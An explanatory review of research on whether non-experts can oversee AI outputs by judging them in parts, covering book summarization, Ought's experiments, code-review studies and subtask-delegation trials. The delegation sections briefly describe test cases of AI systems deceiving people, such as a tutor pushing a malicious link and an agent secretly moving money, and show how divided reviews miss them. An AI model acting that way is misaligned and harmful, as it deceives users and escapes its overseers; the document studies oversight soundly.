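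Neither result requires mistakes to be independent. However, c has to hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened before, so it must be low enough to apply to a tired reviewer.

The guarantees can require many checks. Suppose the list has 100 requirements, the schedule may break only one of them, and the organizer does each check correctly 99% of the time. The organizer would need 302 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. By then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would have fallen to about 5%, even if the AI system always answered adequately. Checking every requirement once would take 100 checks and miss the broken one about 1% of the time.

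Random checks work much better when any false claim is likely to fail them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). A person can test a proposed answer by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong answer fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing five tests is at most 1 in 32. The table compares five such tests with one full recalculation that takes the same total effort.

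| Review | Highest chance of accepting a wrong answer | Lowest chance of accepting a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One full recalculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If the targets are at most 5% and at least 90%, only the five tests meet both. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the human error rates in this example, and no people took part in the paper's experiments. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full recalculation, it also met both targets, and its chance of accepting a right answer rose to 96.6%. Whether smaller checks are better therefore depends on how much more reliably people carry them out.

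A reviewer also needs a complete list of requirements, or some other test that false claims are known to fail, and many AI outputs come with neither.

### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried recursive decomposition on a large and realistic task. They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book.

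People trained the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At the bottom of the tree, that text was a passage from the book, but higher up it consisted of summaries a model had written.

Decomposition made each judgment quick. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. But the procedure saved time overall only because people judged a sample of the tasks. By the researchers' estimates, reading one passage and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes, so doing this for all 200 passages would take around 13 hours, no less than reading the book. A sample may be enough for training, because the model can apply what it learns to other passages. But when an overseer has to approve one particular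 output, a sample may miss the faulty part.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished summaries on 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each book in full. These readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries were better. During training, people agreed less when they found the text they were working from less coherent. That text got worse higher up the tree, so the judgments that covered the most material were probably among the least reliable.

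The best model's summaries were still much worse than human ones on average, although readers scored over 15% of them 5 out of 7 and over 5% of them 6 out of 7. Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

One error came from a scene in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand. In the chapter, this is clearly an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A person judging the next summary up would have compared it with this one and found that they agreed, so every judge above that point could work without error and still approve a false statement. The calculation with 341 judgments leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that judging each part correctly amounts to judging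 the real output.

Other information was lost when summaries were themselves summarized. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The researchers also expected trouble with themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters, because each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter's summary.

They thought letting people look at the original text at every level might have helped, but they didn't try this, partly because their models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can take in far more, so the quality of these summaries doesn't show what AI can do now. When the people judging them checked a summary only against other summaries, they couldn't tell whether those other summaries were accurate, and better models don't remove this problem.

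*AGISF Week 4* lists the book experiment among several ways researchers had applied amplification to language models by 2023. In another, a model answers a question by writing out its reasoning in steps. Zhang and colleagues describe related methods for checking outputs, such as splitting a text into separate facts and comparing each with a reliable source. In many of these methods, a model or program does the dividing and judging, so they provide little evidence about what non-experts can do.

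### Programming in relay

Ought tested whether people could do useful work on a problem in short, separate turns. In a progress update, Ought (2018) called its first experiments exploratory and did not expect them to provide substantial evidence about whether decomposition works.

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that one person could usually solve in 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so lack of time alone probably doesn't explain the low success rate.

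Players spent much of that time catching up. Some used most of their turn to read the puzzle and a long document with no clear next step. They did better when an earlier player had left a small, well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that they could finish without understanding the whole puzzle. Some players started marking which notes others could ignore, and some spent their turn tidying the document.

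Forty-one players worked on one puzzle in turn, for nearly seven hours in total, without solving it. A mistake in a single line of code remained, probably because ten minutes wasn't long enough for a player to understand the program and find it. A long series of reviewers can likewise look at the same work without anyone examining the faulty part closely enough.

Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and the players had little practice. They were also writing programs, which may be harder to split into pieces than checking programs. Ought dropped the relay and turned to experiments in which people worked on separate branches of a tree.

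### Judging arguments one step at a time

The next experiment was much closer to oversight. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw a single step of an argument could together work out whether its conclusion was true. Each conclusion was a claim about a Roger Ebert film review. An Ought employee read the whole review, wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and argued for it. In the fullest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotes from the review supported each subclaim. Another person added quotes that counted against the argument.

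Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and the quotes for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the fullest arguments, Ought found a scoring rule that accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. In effect, one judge who thought a step less than about 23% likely could cause the whole argument to be rejected, so we would expect the rule to reject many true claims.

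Ought also chose this rule after seeing the results, and other rules did much worse. Under a more moderate rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than accepting claims at random. The arguments averaged only about four steps, far fewer than 341.

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and a vote can help with that. But they also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share.

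Under the moderate rule, Ought accepted nine false claims. In eight of these cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person arguing against the claim could only use quotes, and a quote could not show that the connection was missing.

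Short extracts also caused trouble when the evidence against a claim was scattered through the text, as it was for the false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" but meant that they were immature adults. The judges saw at most 200 characters of quotes opposing the claim.

Ought also rejected 12 true claims under this rule. In eight of these cases, mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially, although they had read the whole review and knew the experiment's purpose. A poor division can therefore lead to a wrong verdict even when the judges make no mistakes.

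The results may not apply to other claims, because Ought's staff chose claims that suited two-level arguments. Two levels did not clearly outperform one, so the experiment provides no good evidence that dividing an argument further makes the verdict more accurate, and premise 5 depends on that. Ought hoped that larger trees would eventually let people check arguments from experts in fields they knew nothing about. By 2023 it had built Elicit, a search tool that divides scientific research into smaller tasks and uses AI to help with them. Other researchers tested human judges again in trials published in 2024 and 2026.

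## Reviewing human work in parts: code review and expert judgment

Programmers were splitting up work for review long before anyone suggested doing the same with AI outputs. In code review, a programmer submits a change to a program, and colleagues read and comment on the changed lines before the change is added. Common guidelines are to keep each change small and to submit unrelated changes separately. These guidelines came mostly from interviewing and observing teams, and researchers have since tested parts of them in experiments.

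### Splitting one change into two

Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game. The changes gave one enemy new behavior and reorganized some code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received the code as one change, and half received it as two separate changes. The researchers had planted three faults in the code, so each group of 14 could make at most 42 detections.

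| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting the change didn't help people find more faults. The only statistically significant difference in the table is in false alarms, and it is based on just seven comments. The researchers chose not to apply a standard correction for testing several outcomes, and the difference would not be significant with it. The two groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well.

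Screen recordings suggest why the second group may have raised fewer false alarms. Its members more often opened related files to see how the rest of the program used the code. One reviewer of the combined change objected that only one class (a unit of the program) used a certain method, when other classes used it too. If this explanation is right, people who received separate parts did better because they looked outside them. They had access to the whole program, which reviewers would not have in a scheme where every part has to be self-contained.

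The experiment was a mild test of decomposition. A hundred lines is already manageable, and the two changes had different purposes, so it was obvious where to divide them. Di Biase and colleagues think splitting might matter more for larger changes, or for people who review many changes a day. They also cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks, and took about the same time, when unrelated changes were separated.

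### Large changes and faults that span several places

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, used larger changes and also measured reviewers' working memory. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small change to a text editor and then two large ones. They saw 31 lines of code in the small change, which contained three faults, and 233 and 490 lines in the large ones, which contained ten and nine faults. On average, the developers found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

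Some faults are harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers found one type of fault in small and large changes. In the small change, the code that moves a table column expects the column's old position followed by its new one, but another piece of code supplies them in the opposite order. Reviewers noticed this fault 76% of the time, compared with only 32 to 40% for two similar faults in a large change.

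This is good evidence that people miss more in large changes, but weaker evidence that dividing them helps. The small change was a separate piece of work rather than part of a large one, and everyone reviewed it first. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded people or made them less willing to make an effort. If overload was the reason, people with less working memory should have been affected more, but the data showed no clear sign of this.

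Dividing the small change between two reviewers could have hidden the reversed column positions, because neither piece of code looks wrong on its own.

Forty-five of the developers took a working-memory test that had them remember a series of letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had almost no correlation with how many ordinary faults they found (−0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For faults that required combining information from several places, the correlation was 0.24. That is modest, and the time people spent reviewing mattered more, but it suggests that working memory matters most for comparing parts, which reviewers still have to do after an output is divided.

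Baum and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers with more working memory to changes that are likely to contain such faults, since testing working memory takes only about ten minutes. They also point out that people with average scores can still be useful reviewers.

Reviewers seem to have tired as they did several reviews in a row. They spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review but only 21 on their second, and found fewer faults in the second, even though the researchers had varied which change came first. Any scheme that asks one person for hundreds of judgments could have the same problem.

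The researchers also tested whether the order of the parts matters. Their theory is that a review tool should keep related parts together and show information before the reader needs it. Each developer saw one of the two large changes in a better order, according to this theory, and the other in a worse order. They found a median of 10.1 faults per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but results varied so much between people that this difference could be chance. About half the developers said the change in the worse order was more complicated, and a quarter said the opposite. Order might also matter because most reviewers start with the first file and may have less attention left for the last ones (*First Come First Served*, 2022).

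### Leading inexperienced reviewers through the code

A review tool can also divide the reviewer's task without dividing the change. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tried this with professional programmers at an Indian outsourcing company, most of whom didn't regularly review code. The programmers reviewed the same three text-editor changes that Baum and colleagues had used.

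One group had no guidance. A second had an 18-item checklist with at least one item relevant to each fault. A third had a guided version of the same checklist, which took the group through the change one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant code, and showed only the items that applied to it. Decomposition would similarly give a non-expert a small piece of the output and a specific question about it.

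The table shows the average share of faults that each group found, with the results of Baum and colleagues for comparison.

| Change | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist | Baum's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 faults | 7% | 14% | 20% | 59% |
| Large, 9 faults | 9% | 7% | 6% | 35% |
| Large, 10 faults | 1% | 4% | 2% | 35% |

The guided checklist may have helped with the small change. Its advantage over no guidance was significant in one analysis but disappeared when the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and review time. On the large changes, the guided checklist gave no clear benefit, although people who used it spent about half an hour longer on the three reviews. The ordinary checklist seemed to help somewhat with the last change. Every group found few faults, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of guidance is better.

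The low scores are more informative than the differences between the groups. Even people who were shown the right piece of code with a relevant question about it missed most of the faults. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues think the guided checklist may have been too rigid for large changes, because people couldn't choose what to look at next. But many participants also didn't understand the code. On the two large changes, they answered fewer than half of the questions about it correctly.

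The gap between these programmers and Baum's developers probably exaggerates the effect of experience. More than half of the programmers had already worked over eight hours that day, whereas Baum's developers were mostly volunteers, and the figures include only those who finished all three reviews. Still, these programmers wrote software for a living. An overseer who can't program would probably need much more explanation with each question, and the explanation would have to be correct.

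### Reviewing code that AI has written

No participant in these experiments reviewed AI-written code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how such code is changing review at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026.

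Among those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now catch many small errors. Others shifted because they could no longer read everything line by line. Design and intent are hard to judge from separate parts, so reviewers may be spending more time on the questions that decomposition helps with least.

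Oversized changes were the most frequent problem in the survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said the changes they received were too large at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 13% said less often. About a third said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

Reviewers also can't always count on the author to explain a change. Forty-nine percent said authors were more often unable to explain or justify their changes than before, while 26% said this happened less often. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 61% of 239 respondents called low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers a problem, though more than half of that group considered it a minor one.

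Some of the faults interviewees described would be hard to find by reviewing code in parts. One developer recalled an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but disrupted how people normally viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the fix had been merged. Small changes can also cause trouble if they depend on one another. One team had several such changes under review at once, and nobody could tell what would happen when one was merged.

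Of the developers who used AI to help them review code, 78% said it made their reviews better and 68% said it made them faster. Yet they found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of changes than developers who didn't use AI for review (a correlation of 0.16).

This is only an association, so it doesn't show that AI review fails to save time. People with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI, and one interviewee said this was why he had written his own review agent. Forty-six percent said that at least half the time, they worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

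Newman and colleagues also asked which strategies had helped most, apart from using AI to review. Respondents could pick two.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors give more context about their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
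| The system blocks changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

Limiting the size of changes looks much less popular than the other strategies, but fewer people had experience with it. If respondents chose only among strategies they knew, about 60% of those who knew this one put it in their top two, not far below the figure for authors reviewing their own work. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the strategies led reviewers to find more faults.

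Two of the three most popular strategies give reviewers information that they couldn't get from the change itself, no matter how finely they divided it. A reviewer can't tell whether code does the right thing without knowing what the author wanted it to do. A non-expert judging one part of an AI output would likewise need to know what that part was meant to do.

### Rating the components of a whole

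Researchers who study expert judgment have compared two ways of rating something complex. In a holistic rating, the judge gives the whole thing a single score. In a disaggregated rating, the judge scores each component separately, and the scores are then combined.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at one time refused to rate the components of research proposals separately, because nobody had compared such disaggregated ratings with holistic ones on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) designed two studies to do this in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. The NIH's concern was reasonable, since the value of separate ratings can depend on what the components are.

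How closely non-experts agree with experts can depend on which part of a work they are judging. AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub*, a site run by an association of American colleges, summarizes a study in which experts and non-experts rated speeches using the same scoring guide. Agreement between the two groups, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.63 for the overall score, 0.65 for visual aids, 0.41 for persuasiveness and 0.23 for word choice. The experts also found it hard to agree with one another on persuasiveness and word choice.

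Word choice is a narrower question than the quality of a whole speech, but it was no easier for non-experts to judge as experts would. The components that people agreed on were those they could observe directly. If the same holds for AI outputs, a non-expert might reliably check whether a report cites a source for each claim, but not whether its argument is convincing.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, and rough ratings can be useful when combined. Miller's listeners, for example, judged each feature of a tone crudely but could identify many more tones from all the features together than from any one alone. The designers of a scoring guide also have to decide how much each component counts, and a non-expert would have to trust that decision.

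### When breaking up an estimate helps

Estimating a quantity allows a clearer test because researchers can compare people's answers with the true value. To estimate how many cups of coffee a country drinks in a year, someone could guess the total, or estimate the number of coffee drinkers, the cups each one drinks per day and the days per year they drink it, then multiply the three.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected that breaking an estimate into parts would help only when the quantity was extreme, such as a number in the millions, and people were very uncertain about it. They first reanalyzed two earlier studies, in which this method improved accuracy on nine problems of this kind but not on six others. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, and again found that the method helped with extreme and uncertain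 quantities.

A likely reason is that people have poor intuition for very large numbers, and their guesses can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Multiplying estimates of familiar quantities can then give a more accurate answer, even if each estimate is poor. But someone who already has a good idea of the total gains little from this and has more chances to make a mistake.

The result also depends on whether the errors go in the same direction. If all three coffee estimates are 30% too high, the total is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times the true value. If one is 30% too high, another is 30% too low and the third is correct, the total is only 9% too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Someone who tends to overestimate everything would make correlated errors across the parts.

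### Where the two fields agree

Both fields give reason to doubt that smaller parts are always easier to judge. The programmers in India missed most faults even when the guided checklist showed them a single method, and non-experts disagreed with experts more about word choice than about whole speeches. The results depended on whether people knew enough to judge the part. An overseer deciding when to stop dividing an output should therefore test non-experts on parts with known faults, not just make the parts shorter.

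Mistakes that involve several parts are also a problem in both fields. A code reviewer has to find two pieces that don't match, and in an estimate, errors in the same direction add up even though each one looks small.

In estimation, multiplication combines the parts exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the number of coffee drinkers fits with the number of cups. Even so, breaking up the estimate helped only with certain kinds of problem. Code reviewers and people judging most AI outputs have no such formula, so they need time to compare connected parts and access to the rest of the work while they do it.

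## Experiments in which people judged AI outputs in parts

In the code-review experiments, people wrote the code, and researchers or tools divided it. When a non-expert oversees an AI output, an AI system would often have to divide the output as well as produce it. Several research teams have tested how well people judge outputs that are already divided.

### Repairing programs that GPT-4 had divided

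Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging results in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, write solutions to programming-contest problems, and picked 30 incorrect ones. GPT-4 then split each program into smaller functions and described the purpose of each. Thirty programmers spent 177 hours repairing programs. Eleven were experts, including six medalists in national or international contests. The other 19 could solve medium problems on a practice site but rarely hard ones.

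The researchers measured how helpful a division was by watching people use it. Their measure, assistive value, is

η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

This is the area under a curve that shows how many tests the program passes as someone works on it. It is higher when people fix more of the program sooner. After repairing a program, people also explained how its division had helped or hindered them. The researchers gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse divisions, with these comments, as examples. GPT-4 used the examples to criticize and revise its own divisions and choose the best one.

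Non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63.3% of the divided ones. Experts went from 56.7% to 90%, so non-experts with divided programs did slightly better than experts with the original ones. Dividing the programs also cut the time non-experts needed to pass an average of 68% of the tests from 40 minutes to 12. It helped mostly on hard problems and made little difference when non-experts could repair the original program in under 25 minutes.

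Small pieces alone didn't produce these gains. Wen and colleagues also tried a simple rule that put every loop and if-statement into its own function. The rule produced more pieces than GPT-4's learned method, and simpler ones, but it didn't help people much.

People were also bad at predicting which divisions would help. When programmers saw two divisions of the same program without repairing either, the majority picked the more helpful one only 49.5% of the time. GPT-4 picked correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. How clear a division looks is therefore an unreliable guide for someone designing a review process.

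Some of the helpful divisions made the program's overall plan visible. In one problem, the doors affected one another, but the divided program toggled all the doors by calling a function that toggled a single door. A reader could quickly see that it wrongly treated each door separately. In another program, two functions each checked for a special case, and people who saw them side by side noticed that a third case was missing. A good outline can therefore expose missing material and errors in how the parts work together.

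The experiment tested how well people repaired programs, but an overseer mainly decides whether to accept something. Automatic tests determined whether each program was correct, and people could submit their code while they were still working on it. Every program had a fault, and people knew they were there to debug, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would reject a correct program. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook, and that their non-experts were much more skilled than novices.

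### Sending people only the parts the AI was unsure about

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, describes an experiment in which the AI handled most of the parts itself. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources but tried breaking only 191 of them into parts, chosen mainly because GPT-5-mini was least confident about them. They reported results for 122 of the 191.

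GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them all, and rated its confidence in each answer. When its confidence was below 80%, which happened for about a fifth of the subtasks, it sent the subtask to a person to answer. The people were recruited online and weren't experts in the subjects. GPT-5-mini then combined its own answers and theirs into a final one. The researchers call this subtask delegation.

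The table shows how many questions each method got right. "People alone" means the majority answer of people who saw the whole question and had no help.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Delegation | AI alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, needing a web search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 49% |
| About a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
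| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Extremely hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20% |

Overall, results were worse with delegation than when people had no help. With so few questions of each type, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The factual questions are the best evidence for decomposition here. Many required a chain of separate facts, each of which someone could look up without knowing the rest. People answered about half of these subtasks. Delegation did better than people or the AI alone, but it beat people by only two questions.

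The improvement on long stories is less relevant to oversight. The researchers think that dividing the question directed attention to the right passages. But GPT-5-mini sent people almost none of those subtasks, and delegation scored the same as the AI alone. The simplest explanation is that the AI was answering the questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can judge parts.

Delegation produced wrong answers to all 17 deception questions. People without help answered nine of them correctly, though the paper's introduction describes the result as no improvement. The researchers traced the failure to the way GPT-5-mini divided the conversations. In one, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on gardening topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly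 moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and answered them all itself.

None of these subtasks was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so someone could have answered them all correctly and still had no reason to suspect anything. The researchers suggest telling the model what kind of question it is dividing, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

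Other divisions left out the hardest step. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each statement into formal logic but created no subtask for solving the puzzle, so the puzzle had to be solved in the combination step. The science questions often required people to consider several pieces of expert knowledge together. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask confidently, sent none to people, and reached a wrong answer.

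If people see only the parts an AI system is unsure about, they will miss the mistakes it is confident about. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Changing the confidence threshold wouldn't fix this, because a threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

### Fewer corrections when the model was wrong

Shi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a larger experiment in October 2026. It used 3,957 questions and 416 raters, also recruited online. The questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning, bias, deception, which AI replies people prefer, and whether a household robot should carry out a task.

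The new method, iterative subtask delegation, was designed to keep the original question in view. Gemini 3 Flash stated the overall objective, divided the question into subtasks, and explained why each one mattered. It answered each subtask several times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest for raters to answer. It then either divided the unresolved subtasks again or combined the answers, and the rater decided on a final answer. This is the closest of these experiments to recursive decomposition with a human overseer.

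Three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers counted the most common answer as the group's. Group accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with delegation. Shi and colleagues also calculated group accuracy separately for the questions Gemini got right when it worked alone and those it got wrong. The table shows both results, and the approximate figures are calculated from others in the paper.

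| | Share of questions | Group accuracy without help | Group accuracy with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini right | about 63% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Gemini wrong | about 37% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The overall figure is an average of the two rows above it, weighted by their share of the questions:

0.634 × 0.891 + 0.366 × 0.218 ≈ 0.645

The improvement on questions that Gemini got right raised the overall figure by about seven points, and the decline on questions it got wrong lowered it by about five. People without help corrected about 520 of Gemini's mistakes, and people with delegation corrected about 320.

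Corrections matter most for oversight, because an overseer who always agrees with the model is right whenever the model is but contributes nothing. Delegation slightly raised these raters' overall accuracy but made them much less likely to catch a mistake, so judging them by overall accuracy alone would be misleading.

The answers that Gemini filled in are a likely cause. On the largest set of questions, which covered cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters were therefore mostly reviewing its answers rather than working out their own.

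The decline may have come from seeing a model's answers rather than from dividing the question. Other raters saw three possible answers to the whole question, each with a short reason, from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, almost the same decline as with the divided question. The two methods used different models, so the experiment can't show which is worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), AI-written explanations also made people worse at noticing wrong answers.

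One question shows how dividing a task can push people toward the model's view. Raters read two AI replies to someone who worried that streaming had changed art, and judged which one that person had preferred. All three raters without help correctly chose reply A, while all three with delegation chose B. Gemini had already filled in that B was more empathetic and that B was better overall. That last judgment answers the original question rather than a part of it. The raters with delegation weren't simply rushing, since they took 57 to 347 seconds and those without took 27 to 80.

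Repeated division could also lead people to a wrong answer when the model alone gave the right one. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people, whom it didn't name. Gemini alone correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn. With delegation, the three raters started from different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each ended up with a different wrong director. One rater had seen Refn's name in the first round of subtasks but dropped it in the second.

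The new method did avoid the earlier collapse on deception. On one set of transcripts, in which some agents secretly carried out a harmful task, group accuracy rose from about 61% without help to about 72% with delegation, the same as Gemini's accuracy alone. On another set, it rose only from 46.9% to 48.0%. Stating the objective may have helped, but the questions, model and interface had also changed.

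### Why the comparison is observational

Shi and colleagues warn that these observational comparisons can't establish that delegation caused the differences. They ran each condition as a separate study in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. The people in one condition may have been more careful or knowledgeable. This is a particular concern for the robot questions, which only 11 people answered without help and 43 with delegation.

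The researchers also found two errors in their own data that show how easily a small difference can arise. One affected a set of factual questions, where older data had brought the condition without help to about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the conditions with help. Larger groups usually vote more accurately, so people without help looked better than they were.

On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help because of how they typed them, but less than 0.1% of those from people with delegation. This difference accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage.

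Shi and colleagues corrected both errors. Still, a gain of two points is small enough that some other difference between the groups could explain it. The 14-point decline on questions that Gemini got wrong is harder to explain that way. It came with a rise on questions that Gemini got right, as we would expect if people were copying the model. The raters who saw Sonnet's answers showed the same pattern.

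"Gemini wrong" means that Gemini answered incorrectly when working alone, not that it showed raters a wrong answer. On the factual and cultural questions, Gemini could search the web when it worked alone but not when it helped raters. Some raters may therefore have seen wrong suggestions on questions that count as "Gemini right", or the reverse.

### Judging summaries one clause at a time

Splitting a text by a fixed rule did little for programmers but worked better for checking summaries. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied how consistently people judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. They used 120 summaries of about 200 words each, some of science-fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. Three freelancers with relevant experience, such as editing or reading research papers, judged each summary under each method.

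In one method, judges gave the whole summary a single rating. In the other, the researchers cut its sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, and judges said whether the source supported each piece. The summary's score was then

score = supported pieces / all pieces

Judges agreed more when they judged the summaries in pieces. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between judges' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical articles. Both methods produced the same ranking of the people and models that wrote the summaries.

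Judges can agree more without being more accurate. An average of many yes-or-no answers tends to vary less than a single rating, even if the judges understand the text no better, and two people may use the same rating scale differently. The experiment had no independent record of which pieces were false, so it can't show whether judges caught more errors.

An average score is also a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a single output. If one piece in 20 contains a serious falsehood, the summary still scores 95%. Krishna and colleagues weighted every piece equally, though they acknowledge that some matter more than others.

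The same study found that judges could check half the pieces and still produce scores that ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as checking all of them (a correlation of 0.89). This helps when comparing models, but a random half of the pieces will leave out a single false one half the time.

This method suits faithfulness unusually well, because a summary is faithful if the source supports each of its statements. Judges also checked every piece against the source, while judges in the book-summarization experiment often had only other summaries to check against. However, the score doesn't account for important omissions, and it favors copying. One model's biomedical summaries scored higher than human-written ones because the model copied so much of their wording from the articles.

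Krishna and colleagues also tested whether software could help judges by pointing to the source sentences that matched each piece of a summary. This helped only when the summary was mostly correct or closely copied its source, so judges got the least help with the summaries most likely to contain errors.

### Judging critiques instead of parts

Another proposal leaves the output whole and has the overseer judge an AI system's critiques of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied programs, suggested in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They tested this with 32 graduates, most of them experienced at labeling data, on mathematics and English exam questions that the AI models answered better than the graduates did.

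At the first level, people saw two AI answers to a question and gave their own answer. At the second, they also saw two AI critiques of those answers, and at the third, two critiques of the critiques. The table shows the percentage of questions that people got right.

| Exam and AI model | No AI answers | Two answers | Critiques added | Critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
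| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People did much better once they saw the AI's answers, and at most levels they were also more accurate than the AI material they were judging. The benefit of adding critiques is less clear. Critiques raised accuracy in three of the four rows, but adding critiques of critiques then lowered it in three of the four. If each exam had 64 questions, as the team's other tests did, each of these changes is only one to five questions.

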